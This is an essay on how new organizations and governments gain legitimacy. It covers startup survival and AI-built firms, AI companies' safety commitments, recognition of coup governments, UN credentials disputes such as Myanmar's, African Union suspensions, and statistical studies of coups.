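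Cause and effect are unclear in the Toronto study too. Well-run organizations may have applied for charity registration sooner and been more likely to get it, in which case the charity number was partly a sign of existing strength. The number also lets donors in Canada claim a tax benefit, so it could help an organization survive by bringing in money, even if it didn't improve anyone's opinion of the organization.

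The American survey allows a further check, because it recorded the month in which founders took each step, and Yang and Aldrich could adjust for whether the venture was making money. The table's first column of figures adjusts only for similar steps, and the second adjusts for all the steps together.

| Step taken by the founders | Reduction in closure rate | Reduction with all steps considered |
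|---|---|---|
| Signing an agreement on ownership | 46% | 44% |
| Joining a trade association | 38% | 31% |
| Hiring an accountant | 32% | 28% |
| Retaining a lawyer | 30% | 25% |
| Registering with a government agency | 27% | 15% (could be chance) |
| Starting a business plan | 26% | 23% |

Joining a trade association brings no official powers, yet it went with a larger reduction than registering with the government. A listing in a credit report had no detectable effect. Internal steps did better here than in Toronto, perhaps because Singh and colleagues studied changes to existing organizations, while these founders were setting up routines for the first time. Founders who expect to stay in business are also more likely to pay for a lawyer or join an association, so their plans, rather than the steps, probably explain some of these differences.

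The figures for accountants and lawyers matter a lot for firms built around AI, which may use software for both jobs. An AI agent could do as much for a business's survival as an accountant if the benefit comes from keeping the books in order, but not if it comes from banks and partners trusting books that a qualified person has signed. Yang and Aldrich suggest that professionals make a venture more reliable and accountable to both insiders and outsiders, but their data cannot separate the effect of the work itself from the effect of outsiders' trust.

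### Useful, proper and familiar

In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy according to why outsiders accept an organization. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience benefits from it, and moral legitimacy when the audience thinks its actions or methods are right. It has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand, or take it so much for granted that they can hardly imagine doing without it.

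Residents who like the punctual buses give the group of twelve pragmatic legitimacy. This is close to what Hurd calls self-interest, and is weaker than believing that the group is entitled to its role. Residents who think the watering ban is fair because the group consulted everyone give it some moral legitimacy. The water department has cognitive legitimacy, since hardly anyone asks why a city should have one, but a resident who hears that twelve people and some software run the buses will have many questions.

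Suchman thought cognitive legitimacy was the hardest kind of legitimacy to obtain and the most durable. AI can help a group provide something useful quickly, but it may do little to shorten the years it takes people to stop finding the group strange.

A new organization can gain acceptance faster by looking like something people already know. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt departments, job titles and planning procedures because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. Meeting these expectations brings support and money, which help the organization survive. If the expected procedures get in the way, members may keep them for show and do the real work differently. Even Weber's legal-rational form, with its rule-bound offices, may spread partly because people think a serious organization ought to have it.

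Schoonhoven also advises new firms to copy standard ways of organizing their accounts and customer service, but because this saves them from inventing their own. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm copies for this reason or to gain acceptance. A study of a local newspaper industry by Carroll and Yangchung Huo, which Singh and Lumsden describe, gives some evidence that acceptance and performance can vary separately. Customers, competitors and suppliers mainly affected how many copies papers sold. Political turmoil affected how many papers opened and closed, but not their circulation.

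AI makes the outward forms much easier to copy. The twelve could produce an ethics code, an annual report and a 90-page procedures manual within a week. But these documents would soon lose much of their value as evidence, just as letters to officials do when anyone can generate them. A charity number is harder to imitate because someone outside the group has to grant it.

### Acceptance through numbers

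People may accept a new kind of organization more easily as more examples of it appear. The founders of the hundredth savings bank had to explain why it was better than the others, but no longer had to explain what a savings bank was. Hannan turned this idea into a model in 1986. In the model, as the number of organizations of one kind rises from a low level, people get used to them, so fewer fail and more people start new ones. Once there are many, competition for customers and money outweighs this benefit, so more fail and fewer people start new ones.

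Suppose groups like the twelve begin to appear in other cities, and let *N* be their number. One version of the model, with invented figures, is:

- yearly death rate = 0.20 × exp(−0.02*N* + 0.0001*N*²)
- new groups per year = 4 × exp(0.02*N* − 0.0001*N*²)

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The terms in *N* represent growing acceptance, and those in *N*² represent competition, which is negligible at first but eventually becomes stronger.

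| Groups in existence | Yearly death rate | New groups per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 9.4% | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| 150 | 9.4% | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| 200 | 20.0% | 4.0 | 40.0 |

A group is least likely to die when there are 100 groups of its kind. The number keeps growing past 100 because more groups still start than die, and it settles at about 127, where roughly ten start and ten die each year. If the twelve were the only group of their kind, the group would have an almost 20% chance of dying each year, however well they ran the buses. More imitators would improve its chances, at least until they started bidding for its contracts.

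Singh and Lumsden thought the evidence for this pattern was strong, especially for the rate at which people start new organizations. They cited *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987), which examined American labor unions from 1836 to 1985. The evidence on organizations' deaths was less consistent. Among early American telephone companies, more organizations meant more competition from the start, with no initial benefit. Carroll and Hannan replied that some studies lacked data on the earliest years, when acceptance should matter most, but Singh and Lumsden doubted that this explained every exception.

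The sociologist Lynne Zucker's more basic objection was that nobody had measured acceptance. Researchers had counted organizations and assumed that more organizations meant more acceptance. In the semiconductor industry, for example, early growth in the number of firms could have helped them because they copied one another's technical skills. That would produce the same curve even if customers' attitudes never changed.

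The model also counts a very large firm and a one-person firm equally. This could be a serious flaw when it is applied to firms built around AI, because one person can now start several companies in a month. If people come to accept a new kind of firm by dealing with it, a thousand companies with three customers each would increase acceptance less than the model predicts.

### The discount for firms that don't fit

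Stock markets value companies less when they are hard to classify. Ezra Zuckerman, an economic sociologist, studied American public companies from 1985 to 1994. Securities analysts usually specialize in an industry, and investors rely on them to compare its companies. Zuckerman found that a company's shares traded at a larger discount when fewer of the analysts who specialized in its industries covered it. A company that made both steel and software might be worth less if software analysts ignored it, because investors would struggle to decide what to compare it with.

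Zuckerman called this the illegitimacy discount. It mostly concerns Suchman's cognitive legitimacy, since nobody thinks it is wrong for a company to own both a steelworks and a software business. Poor prospects could explain part of the pattern, because analysts may avoid companies they expect to do badly. But in later work he found that companies that did not fit analysts' categories were more likely to sell off parts of their business. This suggests that managers took the problem seriously enough to reshape their companies for analysts.

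An accounting firm with four people and 200 AI agents could have the same difficulty. It might have the profit margins of a software company and the legal liabilities of an accounting firm. Most such firms are private, so analysts don't cover them, but lenders and large customers also sort applicants into categories. A bank that judges accounting firms by how many qualified staff they have may turn this one down before looking at the quality of its work. The firm could then hire people it doesn't need, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or call itself a software company and lose the customers who want an accountant.

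### Firms built around AI

The record on these firms is still short. In Carey's figures from Stripe for 2025, the best-earning solo startups grew while the typical one earned less than before. The figures show that some customers will buy from a one-person company, but not whether they will stay. A company that started in early 2025 is less than two years old in December 2026, so it is still in the period when the ventures Yang and Aldrich studied closed fastest. Nobody will know before about 2030 whether such firms have a liability of adolescence like that of the Canadian cooperatives.

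New ventures were often very small before AI. Those in the American survey had an average of 1.73 owners, and the typical founders had put in only about $700 during the first year. AI lets such ventures do more, but it also makes them so easy to start that more people may try an idea for a few weeks and drop it. The failure rate of AI firms could then rise even if AI made every serious firm more likely to survive, so a comparison with older startups would have to separate abandoned experiments from businesses that people tried to sustain.

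Founders' commitment may help new ventures survive. In the survey Yang and Aldrich analyzed, ventures with at least one owner working 35 hours a week closed about 25% less often. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for what founders had done, such as raising more money and hiring an accountant. Long hours therefore seem to have helped mainly by giving founders time for these tasks. A founder whose AI agents do the tasks might get the same benefit from working ten hours a week. But a customer deciding whether to sign a three-year contract may still want to see that the founder has given up her other job.

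### AI companies as newcomers

The leading AI companies are young too. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Their enormous numbers of users already give them plenty of pragmatic legitimacy. They find it harder to persuade governments and the public that private companies should be building systems they themselves describe as dangerous.

One way to do this is to let outsiders test their models. As with the Toronto charities, the endorsement comes from someone else, and it is worth more if the company cannot choose a friendly tester or hide a bad result. On November 9, 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised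 to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

Signing alongside governments gives a company some standing, but a promise that leaves the company so much discretion is weak evidence of how it will behave. It would fit Meyer and Rowan's account if companies adopted the expected safety procedures and left their main work unchanged. Counting how often a test has delayed or stopped a release could help show whether this has happened.

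*The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* argues that organizations that try too hard to appear legitimate risk looking manipulative. The risk may be greatest for a company whose reputation depends on one virtue, because critics will judge it by that virtue.

Anthropic has presented itself as unusually careful about safety. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000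 signatures within a week. The signatures are better evidence of lost moral legitimacy among people who follow AI closely than among customers, who can doubt a company's safety and still pay for its models.

Anthropic's position is that it holds back when it sees reason to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published 12 days after the statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Waiting is a greater sacrifice for a company than signing a declaration, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity. But it may do little to reduce danger. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters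 at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

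## How states decide whom to treat as a government

When soldiers depose a president and send their own ambassador abroad, each foreign government decides for itself whether to receive him. Over the past century, governments have followed several conflicting rules for making this decision. They have no official register of governments to consult, like the company register a bank can check when it doubts whether a new chief executive may sign for a company.

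Suppose that forty people, including army officers and engineers, seize the capital of a country of four million. Their AI agents take over most of the ministries' work, so pensions still arrive on time. The elected president escapes and asks other countries not to deal with the forty. A year later the forty control the whole country, with no rival government inside it. Six months after that they hold an election, and their leader, a colonel, wins 88% of the vote.

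None of this would normally affect recognition of the state. The country would keep its borders, its debts and its membership of the United Nations, and the dispute would be about who may act for it. Foreign governments could deal with the forty without formally recognizing them. A consul might ask them to release a jailed tourist, and lawyers would not usually treat that as recognition unless the consul's government intended it to be.

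### Effective control

Under one rule, whoever actually controls a country is its government. The best-known statement of this rule comes from an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and governed until August 1919. A restored government later cancelled his contracts. Britain objected on behalf of an oil company with a concession from Tinoco's government and the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in that government's notes.

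William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, arbitrated the case. The United Nations' text of *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) records that 20 governments had recognized Tinoco. The United States had refused to do so because of how he took power, and Britain had probably followed its lead. Costa Rica argued that Britain could not rely on a government it had never recognized.

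Taft disagreed. He wrote that non-recognition is usually evidence that a government lacks control, but that it is weaker evidence when states withhold recognition because the government came to power illegally. He asked whether Tinoco had established his government, with "no opposing force assuming to be a government in its place". For two years the courts had sat, Congress had legislated and the public had acquiesced, so Taft held that this was a real government whose acts could bind Costa Rica. He held that Tinoco's breach of the constitution did not matter, because otherwise no revolution could produce a new government. Costa Rica still won most of the case on narrower grounds. The bank's money had gone to Tinoco and his brother for their own use as the regime collapsed, and the oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution.

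The forty would fail Taft's test in their first week and probably pass it after a year. AI would help them more under this rule than under any other, because much of Taft's evidence was that public business had continued, and AI could help them keep it running. But he also looked for public acceptance over a substantial period, which AI could not shorten.

### The Tobar doctrine

In March 1907 Carlos Tobar, an Ecuadorian diplomat, proposed that the American republics jointly refuse to recognize governments that came to power by force. Soler (1930), in *La Doctrina Estrada*, explains that Tobar hoped to discourage civil wars, and thought an intervention that the republics had agreed on was not really an intervention. That December the Central American states promised not to recognize such a government until freely elected representatives had reorganized the country under a constitution.

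A second treaty, in 1923, was much stricter. Even a properly elected president could not get recognition if he had led the coup, was related by blood or marriage to one of its leaders, or had been a minister in the six months before the coup.

Paying pensions on time would not help the forty gain recognition under either treaty. Their election might satisfy the 1907 treaty, though. Taft noted that every country in that treaty except Nicaragua had recognized Tinoco after his new constitution and his election by 61,000 votes to 259. The 1923 treaty would exclude both the colonel and his brother-in-law, however many votes they won.

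### Making no pronouncement

Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice of recognizing governments on September 27, 1930. Mexico had struggled to get recognition after its revolution, and he called recognition demeaning because it let foreigners judge a country's internal affairs. From then on, Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it thought fit, without commenting on a government's right to rule.

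Jessup (1931), in *The Estrada Doctrine*, an editorial in an American law journal, had some sympathy with this but pointed out that diplomats must still deal with somebody. Under the doctrine, Mexico does not have to announce which side it considers the government, but it will sometimes have to decide. Suppose that in the first week the forty hold the capital while troops loyal to the president hold the ports. Mexico's ambassador would have to choose which side's officials to call about a detained ship and, if Mexico owed the country money, which side to pay.

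Britain adopted a similar practice half a century later. Until then it had generally recognized whoever was in control, but many people took recognition to mean approval, which was especially embarrassing in the case of Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. In April 1980 the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that Britain would recognize only states, not governments. It would decide how to deal with a new regime by considering whether the regime controlled the country and seemed likely to keep control. Britain has sometimes departed from this policy, as over Venezuela in 2019.

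After a year, the British ambassador would probably be meeting the forty's ministers, and everyone else would have to infer from those meetings whether Britain regarded the forty as a government. This is inconvenient for banks and judges, who used to be able to ask the Foreign Office and get a clear answer.

### What recognition unlocks

A recognized government can send ambassadors, who have immunity from arrest, and can take over the country's embassies. Its staff abroad can then issue passports and explain its case to host countries' ministers.

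A recognized government can also get access to the state's money. Suppose the country's central bank has $2 billion on deposit in London, and both the colonel and the exiled president write to claim it. If the London bank pays someone who has no authority to receive the money, it may still owe $2 billion to the person who does. It will therefore probably freeze the account until a government or a court says who is entitled to the deposit. In the meantime, the forty would control the ministries but could not spend the $2 billion.

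Unrecognized governments also have difficulty borrowing. In principle, Taft's ruling reassures lenders, because debts that a government in control takes on for public purposes bind its successors. But the Royal Bank of Canada had to argue its claim years later, and lost. The United States had warned its citizens in February 1917 that it would not support any claims arising from business with Tinoco. After a warning like that, a lender will ask for higher interest or refuse to lend.

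A government also needs recognition to make treaties with states that care about it. Costa Rica declared war on Germany under Tinoco, but the Allies did not let it sign the Treaty of Versailles because the leading Allies did not recognize his government.

Recognition can affect private businesses in court. The Soviet government seized a company's timber by decree and sold it to a buyer who brought it to London, and the company sued. In 1920 an English judge ruled for the company because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government, so he could not give effect to the decree. Britain then recognized that government de facto, meaning as the power in control, and in 1921 the Court of Appeal ruled for the buyer. Yet Soler notes that English courts denied the Soviet agent Leonid Krasin diplomatic immunity from a lawsuit because the recognition was only de facto and conditional.

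Since 1980 English judges have more often had to decide for themselves whether a group is a government. In 1991 a ship carrying rice for Somalia could not unload in Mogadishu because of the fighting, so the cargo was sold and the proceeds went to the court in London. An interim government claimed the money. The judge considered whether it was the constitutional government, how much of the country it administered, what dealings Britain had with it and, as a lesser factor, whether other countries recognized it. He refused to hand over the money. Under this test, an exiled president would have a stronger claim than the forty to be the constitutional government, but the forty would administer more of the country.

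### The UN Credentials Committee

The United Nations can't decline to comment on governments, as Mexico does, because it has to decide who sits and votes for each member. Under its *Rules of Procedure*, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs credentials naming the country's representatives and sends them to the Secretary-General, if possible a week before the General Assembly's annual session opens. The Assembly then appoints nine countries to a Credentials Committee, which examines the credentials and reports back. If another member challenges a representative's admission, that representative sits provisionally, with full rights, until the Assembly decides.

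Most decisions about whose representatives to accept at the United Nations are routine. The UN's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) shows that by November of that year 84 members had sent formal credentials, 106 had sent only a copy or a letter, and Sierra Leone had sent nothing. The committee accepted the representatives of all 191 on the understanding that the missing formal credentials would follow. The other two members, Myanmar and Afghanistan, each had two rival sets of representatives. The chair proposed postponing both cases, and nobody asked for a vote.

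The rules require the foreign minister to sign the credentials but don't say how to choose between two people who claim that office. UN members tried to agree on a test in 1950, when the Communists controlled mainland China but the Nationalists still held China's seat. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Political Committee* (1950), Britain proposed recognizing a government's right to represent its country if it controlled nearly all the territory, had the obedience of most of the people and looked permanent. Cuba also wanted the government to have the population's consent and to respect human rights. The Nationalist delegation wanted that consent expressed in free or internationally supervised elections, which the Communists had not held.

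A subcommittee produced a compromise list of factors, including control, acceptance by the population and willingness to carry out the UN Charter. The full committee deleted the list by 27 votes to 13, with 14 abstentions, and Britain voted for the deletion. The United Nations' *Letter dated 29 December 1950 from the Acting Secretary-General* (1951) reproduces the final resolution, under which each dispute is to be considered in light of the principles of the Charter and "the circumstances of each case". Under the same resolution, the Assembly's attitude does not by itself affect members' own relations with the country concerned. A UN seat is therefore strong evidence of a government's standing, but it does not oblige other states to open embassies.

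### Myanmar's seat

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021. Later that month Kyaw Moe Tun, the country's ambassador to the UN, denounced the coup in the General Assembly, and the army dismissed him the next day. He kept working for the government that had appointed him, and he now represents the National Unity Government, which opponents of the coup formed.

Both sides have claimed Myanmar's UN seat ever since, and the UN has repeatedly postponed choosing between them. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported the first postponement in December 2021 and said the sitting ambassadors would stay for the time being. On December 12, 2025, the Assembly adopted that year's credentials report by consensus, according to the Permanent Mission of Myanmar to the United Nations (2025), and Kyaw Moe Tun again kept his place.

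The military then tried harder to remove Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun. It held an election that its opponents called a sham, and a military-backed government took office. On September 13, 2026, that government announced it had revoked his status, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reports that the government chose Aung Thurein, a former colonel, to replace him.

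On December 2, 2026, the committee deferred the matter again, leaving it for the following year without deciding between the claims, so Kyaw Moe Tun continues in the seat (Radio Free Asia Burmese service, 2026). The committee's members were China, Russia, the United States, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. China and Russia back the military's side, but their membership has not been enough to win it the seat.

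The deferral leaves both claims to the seat open, but it lets Kyaw Moe Tun, a critic of the army, keep speaking for Myanmar at the UN for another year. A statement by 191 civil society groups, in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), overstates this as a decision to retain his credentials and a public rejection of Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup. The groups acknowledge that the seat does not protect anyone from airstrikes, which killed at least 100 people between November 19 and early December, by DVB's count.

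Postponing a decision on credentials helps a sitting ambassador only in bodies that have one. Two delegations from Myanmar submitted credentials to a UN trade conference in Geneva in October 2025. UNCTAD's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2025) records that the committee chose to wait for guidance from New York and accredited neither, so Myanmar had no delegation. Who represents a state can also vary between international bodies. At the International Court of Justice, the military's representatives defended Myanmar against the charge of genocide on which the court ruled in November 2026.

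In 2024 the committee also accepted delegates from Mali, Niger, Gabon and Guinea, although soldiers had taken power in all four. None of the four had a rival delegation before the committee. For the forty, a lot might therefore depend on the old president's ambassador in New York. If he resigned or changed sides, their nominee would probably take the seat without a dispute, but if he held out, they might still be waiting for it five years later.

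### The African Union's rule

All four of those governments were suspended from the African Union at the time. The union has a rule much like Tobar's, but suspension only bars a government from the union's meetings and doesn't require other African states to close their embassies.

The Lomé Declaration of 2000 defined unconstitutional changes of government to include military coups, takeovers by mercenaries or rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing a fair election. An African Union charter adopted in 2007 extended this definition to constitutional changes that prevent a democratic transfer of power. After an unconstitutional change of government, the union's Peace and Security Council suspends the country until constitutional order returns. Article 25 of the charter also bars the perpetrators from standing in the elections held to restore democracy.

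| Country | Coup | Election since the latest coup | African Union's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | None | Suspended 2020, readmitted that October, suspended again June 2021 |
| Guinea | September 2021 | December 2025, coup leader won | Suspended 2021, readmitted after the election |
| Niger | July 2023 | None | Suspended August 2023 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | April 2025, coup leader won | Suspended August 2023, readmitted April 2025 |
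| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Scheduled for December 6, 2026 | Suspended November 2025 |

Mali shows the danger of readmitting a country early. The African Union let it back in less than two months after suspending it, once the officers had installed a civilian president. Seven months later Colonel Assimi Goïta removed the president and took the post himself. In 2025 Goïta obtained a renewable five-year term without an election. The chair of the African Union Commission went to Bamako on July 12, 2026, and Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026) describes him as determined to return Mali to legality through diplomacy.

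Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, has also ruled without an election. allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026) reports that he became transitional president in 2025, which extends military rule until at least 2030, and that his government dissolved the political parties. The most serious threat to him so far came on August 29, 2026, from his own soldiers, apparently including junior officers and frontline troops, who had been suffering the losses in a war against jihadists that was going badly. He seems to have been much less worried about exclusion from the African Union.

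In Gabon and Guinea, the coup leaders stood for president under new constitutions. General Brice Oligui Nguema won almost 95% of the vote in Gabon. In Guinea, General Mamady Doumbouya won about 87%, although the junta's original transition charter had barred him from running. The union readmitted both countries despite Article 25.

Guinea-Bissau is harder to judge, because nobody knows who won the election that the coup interrupted. *Guinée-Bissau : Embaló revient* (Ouitona, 2026) recounts that both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his rival Fernando Dias claimed victory in November 2025. Soldiers took over just before the electoral commission was due to announce provisional results. The commission said it could not finish its work because ballots, tally sheets and data servers had been seized or destroyed. Dias accused Embaló of arranging a fake coup to avoid defeat, but no public inquiry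 has established this.

The junta then wrote a new constitution. In August 2026, 70% of voters approved it, according to the provisional count, in a referendum that the main opposition boycotted. The constitution requires presidential candidates to have lived in the country continuously for five years. Embaló, who had spent months in exile, announced in September that he would run anyway. A junta can therefore shape an election through the rules for candidates even if none of its members runs.

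### Does the rule reward staged elections?

Critics say the African Union has taught coup leaders how to get readmitted. They write a constitution that lets them run, keep their strongest rivals off the ballot and win by an enormous margin. Gabon's suspension lasted 20 months. Two earlier coup leaders, Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz in Mauritania in 2009 and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi in Egypt in 2014, had already shown that this approach could work. The union has also been inconsistent about whom it suspends, and took no such action against Chad in 2021 after the army put the late president's son in power. The threat of suspension can hardly deter an officer who expects his country to miss a year or two of the union's meetings and then regain full membership.

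Defenders of readmission reply that the African Union has to deal with coups that have already succeeded. A coup leader would have no reason to hold an election if his country would stay suspended even after he won. Mali and Niger have held none, and the union has found little to offer their rulers. Gabon at least has a president with a fixed term, and his opponents can demand that he leave when it ends. Readmission also lets the union talk to the government regularly, which matters where fighting is spreading across borders.

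I don't expect this rule to deter the forty much. The defense is a good reason to readmit some elected coup leaders, but not to keep a ban that the union doesn't enforce. The union could instead make readmission depend on who was free to run and who counted the votes. That would be harder for the colonel to satisfy than a bare requirement to hold an election, but less absolute than the charter.

Central America's experience suggests that an absolute ban on recognizing coup governments is hard to maintain. General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez became president of El Salvador after a coup in December 1931, and the 1923 treaty plainly ruled out recognizing him. The United States and El Salvador's neighbors refused to recognize him at first, but he stayed in power, and by early 1934 they had done so.

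## Statistical studies of coups: insiders, publics and foreign reactions

General Manuel Orellana also seized power in neighboring Guatemala around that time, but he resigned after the United States withheld recognition (Goemans and Marinov 2011, *Electoral Reversals*). Only one of the two generals gave way, so single cases can't show how often refusing recognition works. Researchers have compiled lists of hundreds of coups to try to find out. They have also used these lists to study a coup's first hours, when the plotters' most important audience is the rest of the army.

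### Making other officers expect success

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh analyzed 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He also spent about 300 hours interviewing participants in ten attempts in Ghana. The book examines in detail seven Ghanaian cases from 1967 to 1981 and the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991.

Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, like the one among the city's officials, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox,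 2022), Singh adds that some officers backed a side they wanted to lose because they feared a civil war. These accounts may be a little flattering, since preventing bloodshed is a more respectable motive than personal safety.

Plotters therefore have to make other officers believe that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". A radio station is useful because it reaches every barracks at once, and each officer knows that the others are listening too. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the message should be that almost everyone in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. Plotters waste their airtime if they use it to explain why their cause is just. Singh thinks Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela failed, despite wide support, because the plotters' message was garbled.

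In Moscow the plotters had the support of the senior commanders and much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. In Singh's account, Yeltsin's side spread false reports that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey them, called off an attack on the parliament building and soon gave up.

Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that all the Ghanaian cases fit the theory. In 1967 the plotters controlled the messages and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. She thinks loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, notes that the statistics support the theory through only two factors, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier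 coups. Neither factor measures what anyone said on the radio, so the statistics don't settle the matter.

### Rank and political position

Singh grouped coup plotters by military rank: the top, usually generals; the middle, majors to colonels, who command the fighting units; and the bottom, enlisted men to captains. He found that coups led by higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

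Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, measured a similar difference in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They classed plotters as insiders if they belonged to the political elite, for example as defense minister or member of a ruling junta, and as outsiders if they did not. Gamal Abdel Nasser was an outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup but an insider by 1954, when he sidelined General Naguib, although he was still a colonel.

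| Coup leaders | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Political insiders | 191 | 76.4% |
| Political outsiders | 286 | 29% |

Singh attributes the advantage of rank to soft power. A general has the connections and influence to make other officers believe that a coup is already over. But Sutton points out that generals may also control more force.

Insiders and outsiders may also choose different moments to act. A defense minister can wait until he is fairly sure of his colleagues, while a captain who is about to be arrested may have to gamble. If so, promoting the captain would not raise his chances from 29% to 76%. The colonel who led the forty in the invented coup would probably count as an outsider, so he would need unusually favorable conditions for an even chance of success.

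### What the public can change

Singh argues that plotters pay little attention to public opinion and that unpopular coups are no more likely to fail. In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he reports that the plotters he studied mostly assumed people would support them. Coup attempts were more common in presidential election years, which suggests that some plotters wanted to stop voters from getting their way. People who dislike military rule in general may still approve of a coup afterwards. Good Authority reports that 64% of survey respondents in Mali were satisfied that a coup had succeeded, although a majority opposed military rule.

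The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* disputes Singh's view of the public, finding that virtually every successful coup of the past two decades had some civilian support. But its figures leave out failed coups. If those had just as much civilian support, the support made no difference to which coups succeeded.

Orbach's objection is stronger, because he shows how belief in a ruler can affect what officers expect. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Most soldiers believed that his authority was divine, so no general could expect others to join him in defying the emperor. In July 1944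 German plotters assured officers that the whole army had joined them. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, hardly anyone believed them, because both sides took ordinary soldiers' loyalty to Hitler for granted.

Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it leaves out both cases and the Kapp Putsch. In those two cases, it was enough for an officer to know that other soldiers revered the emperor or Hitler, whether or not he did himself. He was in the same position as the city officials who had no view of the twelve.

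It is harder to tell whether legitimacy prevents coup attempts. Singh's early results showed no link between type of government and coup attempts. By 2022 he thought the most vulnerable governments were weakly organized dictatorships and new democracies that were not very democratic. Long-established democracies and well-organized dictatorships rarely have coups. He says this could be because people accept these governments or because their security services catch plotters early.

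### Foreign condemnation and the selection problem

A coup leader who has won over the army must still keep power. *Even Generals Need Friends*, by Clayton Thyne, Jonathan Powell and colleagues, uses data on domestic and foreign responses to successful coups to test whether hostile reactions shorten a leader's time in office. It also considers whether the effect depends on the consistency of the reactions, the Cold War, and the country's relations with other states before the coup. According to Good Authority's summary in *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), harsh reactions from domestic groups and the international community forced coup leaders to retreat from politics.

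This is some of the most direct evidence that recognition limits power. But foreign governments don't condemn coups at random, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 officers have just taken power, 50 with a firm grip and 50 with a shaky one. Whether or not foreign governments condemn them, 80% of the firm rulers and 20% of the shaky ones will still rule in two years. Foreign governments don't want to quarrel with someone they will have to deal with for years, so they condemn 40 of the shaky rulers and only 10 of the firm ones.

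| | Rulers | Still in power after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned | 50 | 16 (32%) |
| Not condemned | 50 | 34 (68%) |

Condemned rulers could be less than half as likely to last even if condemnation had no effect on any of them, because foreign governments may condemn the juntas they expect to fall. Researchers can adjust for visible signs of strength, such as a leader's rank, but an ambassador may know that a junta is about to split from information that no dataset records. If governments instead saved their harshest sanctions for the most secure juntas, a simple comparison would make sanctions look less effective than they are.

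The same problem arises before a coup. Officers who expect everyone to reject them mostly don't try, so those who do try usually have some reason to expect acceptance. We therefore can't infer from a success rate of about 50% how an officer picked at random would fare. As Capozza's model implies, the rate also partly reflects how much risk plotters will take.

### Elections after coups

Goemans and Marinov found that 25% of the 167 successful coups from 1960 to 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 between 1991 and 2004.

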